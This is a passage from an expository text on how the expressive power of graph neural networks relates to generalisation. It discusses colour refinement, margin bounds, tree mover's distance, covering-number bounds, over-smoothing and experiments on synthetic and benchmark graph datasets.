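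The vectors of the six-cycle and the two triangles are identical, so no boundary can separate them. If the starting colours also record whether a node lies on a triangle, the graphs have no colours in common, and their vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, the greatest possible distance between two such vectors.

Extra power can help even when colour refinement separates every pair of training graphs. Suppose each graph consists of a random 30-node tree and, beside it, either a six-cycle or two triangles, chosen by a coin toss. The label records which. There are about 15 billion different trees with 30 nodes, so 1,000 training graphs almost certainly contain 1,000 different trees, and colour refinement separates them all. A standard GNN can memorise each tree's label, but the trees carry no information about the label, so it can only guess on new graphs. An audit like Zopf's would find no collisions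 in this training set and an accuracy ceiling of 100%, although a standard GNN's error on the population cannot fall below 50%. A network that receives triangle counts learns the rule quickly.

Franks and colleagues proved that one round of colour refinement can completely separate some sets of graphs that no linear boundary can separate by label. Adding one pattern as a feature makes such a boundary possible. In their experiment on 1,000 graphs of this kind, a standard GNN had a test accuracy between 47.9% and 49.0%, depending on the size of the graphs. With the added pattern, it reached 100% at every size.

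More power can also shrink the margin, and they constructed pairs of graphs whose vectors move closer together when a pattern is added. For a variant of the vectors in which distances never shrink, they give a condition that guarantees a wider margin. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the amount by which the added patterns increase the squared distance between graphs $i$ and $j$. The margin grows if

$$\min_{y_i \neq y_j} \Delta_{ij} \;>\; \max_{y_i = y_j} \Delta_{ij},$$

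so every pair with different labels has to move apart by more than any pair with the same label.

The reason is that twice the margin is the shortest distance between a weighted average $\bar{x}$ of the vectors with one label and a weighted average $\bar{z}$ of the vectors with the other. With weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ that each add up to 1, and squared distances $D$,

$$\|\bar{x}-\bar{z}\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\beta_j D_{ij} - \tfrac12\sum_{i,i'}\alpha_i\alpha_{i'} D_{ii'} - \tfrac12\sum_{j,j'}\beta_j\beta_{j'} D_{jj'}.$$

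The first sum grows by at least the left side of the condition, and the two subtracted terms together grow by at most the right side.

Franks and colleagues also ran a test on random graphs with 20 nodes, where the task was to predict the exact number of four-cycles. The added feature recorded whether each node lies on a four-cycle, and a linear classifier predicted the number from the vectors.

| Edge probability | Test accuracy, colour refinement | Test accuracy with four-cycles | Margin with four-cycles |
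|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.3% | 99.9% | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 98.2% | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 5.4% | 78.9% | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 7.3% | 0.002 |

Training accuracy with four-cycles was 100% in every row, so the gap between training and test accuracy is almost 93 points in the last row. Franks and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the shrinking margin. But the results don't distinguish this explanation from another, which is that denser graphs have many more possible answers, since the average number of four-cycles rises from about 0.1 to more than 50.

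On real datasets without node features, the added patterns sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the linear classifier. Cycles of three and four nodes raised its test accuracy on ENZYMES from 34.1% to 40.6%. On PROTEINS, cycles of three to six nodes raised training accuracy from 79.9% to 92.1% but lowered test accuracy from 68.1% to 64.9% and the margin from 0.090 to 0.050. GNNs with the same kind of features did better than plain GNNs on all five real datasets.

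The margin bound is often uninformative too. On ENZYMES the margin for colour refinement was 0.023, so $1/\lambda^2$ is about 1,900, more than three times the number of graphs in the dataset. The theory also treats the GNN as a linear classifier. Franks and colleagues proved that idealised training reaches the widest margin, but only for GNNs without non-linear functions.

### From "same or different" to a distance

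Subramonian and colleagues objected that colour refinement does not record how different two graphs are. The tree mover's distance measures this difference as the least total change that turns one graph's collection of computation trees into the other's. The distance between decalin and bicyclopentyl is zero because their trees are the same. The distance between 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane is zero for shallow trees and positive for deeper ones.

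To get a bound, we divide the space of graphs into $K$ cells so small that the network's loss varies by at most $\varepsilon$ among graphs with the same label in a cell. Counting the two labels separately doubles the number of cells. The gap then has two parts. The loss on an unseen graph may differ by up to $\varepsilon$ from the loss on training graphs in the same cell, and some cells may contain more or fewer training graphs than their share of the population. For losses between 0 and 1, a theorem that Xu and Mannor proved in 2012 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

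$$\text{gap} \;\leq\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With 10,000 training graphs and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.12 for 100 cells, 0.37 for 1,000 and 1.18 for 10,000. Smaller cells reduce $\varepsilon$ but increase $K$. If every colour class has its own cells, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound again depends on the number of classes. Using the distance improves on that bound when many classes lie close enough to share a cell.

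According to Vasileiou and colleagues, bounds of this type require the network to be Lipschitz, so its output changes by at most a constant times the distance between the graphs. They also require the space of graphs to be compact, so finitely many balls of any chosen radius cover it. Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2024), in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, constructed distances that meet both conditions for graphs with node features. GNNs can separate any two graphs that are far apart under these distances. Earlier distances either did not handle node features or lacked one of the other properties. The resulting bounds hold for any distribution of graphs.

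Wittig and colleagues use the same idea to choose the training set. Suppose every possible input lies within 0.01 of some training graph, and neither the network nor the target function changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. If the network's error is at most 0.01 on each training graph, its error on any graph is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. This worst-case guarantee includes graphs much larger than those in the training set. It requires a training set that covers the whole space and a training penalty that limits the network's sensitivity.

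Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, extended the tree mover's distance to more expressive architectures by adding to the trees the extra information that these architectures use. They assume that the probability of each label changes gradually with the chosen distance. Their bound has one term for the size of the network and its weights and another for the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph.

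If decalin is a training graph and bicyclopentyl is a test graph, a standard GNN treats them as the same graph, at distance zero, while a more expressive network puts them some distance apart. If their labels agree, the more expressive network moves the test graph away from the training graph for no benefit. If their labels are opposite, the standard GNN violates the assumption that graphs at distance zero have the same label. In this analysis, the best architecture separates graphs exactly as much as the labels require.

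### Graphs that a trained network nearly merges

Even when a network gives two graphs different outputs, the difference may be too small to matter. Maskey and colleagues show in Theorem 3.4 that the outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the graphs, where $L$ is a product of one factor for each layer and one for the classifier. Keeping the weights small tightens bounds on the generalization gap, but it also reduces $L$ and so limits how different the outputs for two similar graphs can be.

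The readout can make the difference even smaller. For example, a three-layer network with a mean readout might give each node a number between 0 and 1 in a graph with 3,000 nodes and at most four neighbours per node. Swapping two edges whose corresponding ends have the same features but different colours can affect only the four endpoints and their neighbours. That is at most 16 nodes, so the output changes by at most 16/3,000, or about 0.005. If the two graphs have opposite labels, the network can classify both correctly only if its margin on at least one of them is about 0.005 or less.

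Aggregation can also shrink small differences. Suppose a node has two neighbours with values $-s$ and $s$ in one graph and 0 and 0 in the other. Both pairs add up to 0, so a plain sum does not separate them. A layer that sums $\max(0, x - b)$ over the neighbours separates them only if the threshold $b$ lies between $-s$ and $s$, and the results then differ by $s - |b|$. If we draw $b$ evenly from −1 to 1, the root-mean-square difference is

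$$\Big(\tfrac12\int_{-s}^{s}(s-|b|)^2\,db\Big)^{1/2} = \frac{s^{3/2}}{\sqrt3}.$$

For $s = 0.01$ this is about 0.0006, so a typical threshold reduces a difference of 0.01 to less than a tenth of its size. Mathematicians call a lower bound of this form, a constant times a power of the distance, a Hölder condition. With an exponent above 1, smaller differences shrink by a larger factor, and the next layer can shrink them again.

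Deep networks that average also over-smooth, as Ayday and colleagues show for a linear GCN. In a six-cycle where each node takes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values, differences between nodes shrink by at least a third per layer. After 20 layers they are at most 0.03% of their original size. Extra layers allow more rounds of colour refinement in theory, but in practice such a network loses the differences between nodes.

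A trained network may treat many colour classes as almost the same, which is one reason the number of classes is a poor guide to the generalisation gap.

### Experiments with more expressive networks

Maskey and colleagues tested the trade-off on a synthetic task in which the label depends on the number of cycles in the graph. They trained networks with increasing separating power. Networks that received counts of short cycles had the lowest test error, while the most expressive networks overfitted and did worse on unseen graphs. This supports the idea that the best architecture matches the task, although the task's design favours networks that already count cycles.

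They also replaced increasing shares of the labels in BZR, MUTAGENICITY and NCI109 with random ones, without changing the graphs. The training loss still fell to zero, but the test error rose sharply. The architecture's separating power did not change, so it cannot explain the rise.

Bounds for a whole class of networks do not capture this difference, because the class has the same Rademacher complexity for real and random labels. A bound can distinguish the two cases only if it depends on the labels or the trained weights. Some bounds use margins or label-dependent distances for this purpose, but their constants are usually too large to give a useful guarantee.

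Ayday and colleagues make a similar criticism of learning-theory bounds in general. These bounds do not account for the training process, so they cannot explain why many GNNs get worse with depth, or why some do well only when neighbouring nodes tend to have the same label.

Ayday and colleagues report that the VC dimension also gives only trivial bounds for predictions about single nodes, where the training and test nodes usually belong to one graph. They quote a bound for GCNs with a factor $n^2/(m(n-m))$, where $n$ is the number of nodes and $m$ is the number with labels. With 2,708 nodes, as in Cora, and 140 labels, this factor is about 20 before it is multiplied by other terms.

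*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) extends the covering approach to predictions about nodes and missing edges. *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph* (2026) also uses covers, for networks trained on one large random graph. It describes covering numbers as generally suboptimal and leaves sharper methods to future work.
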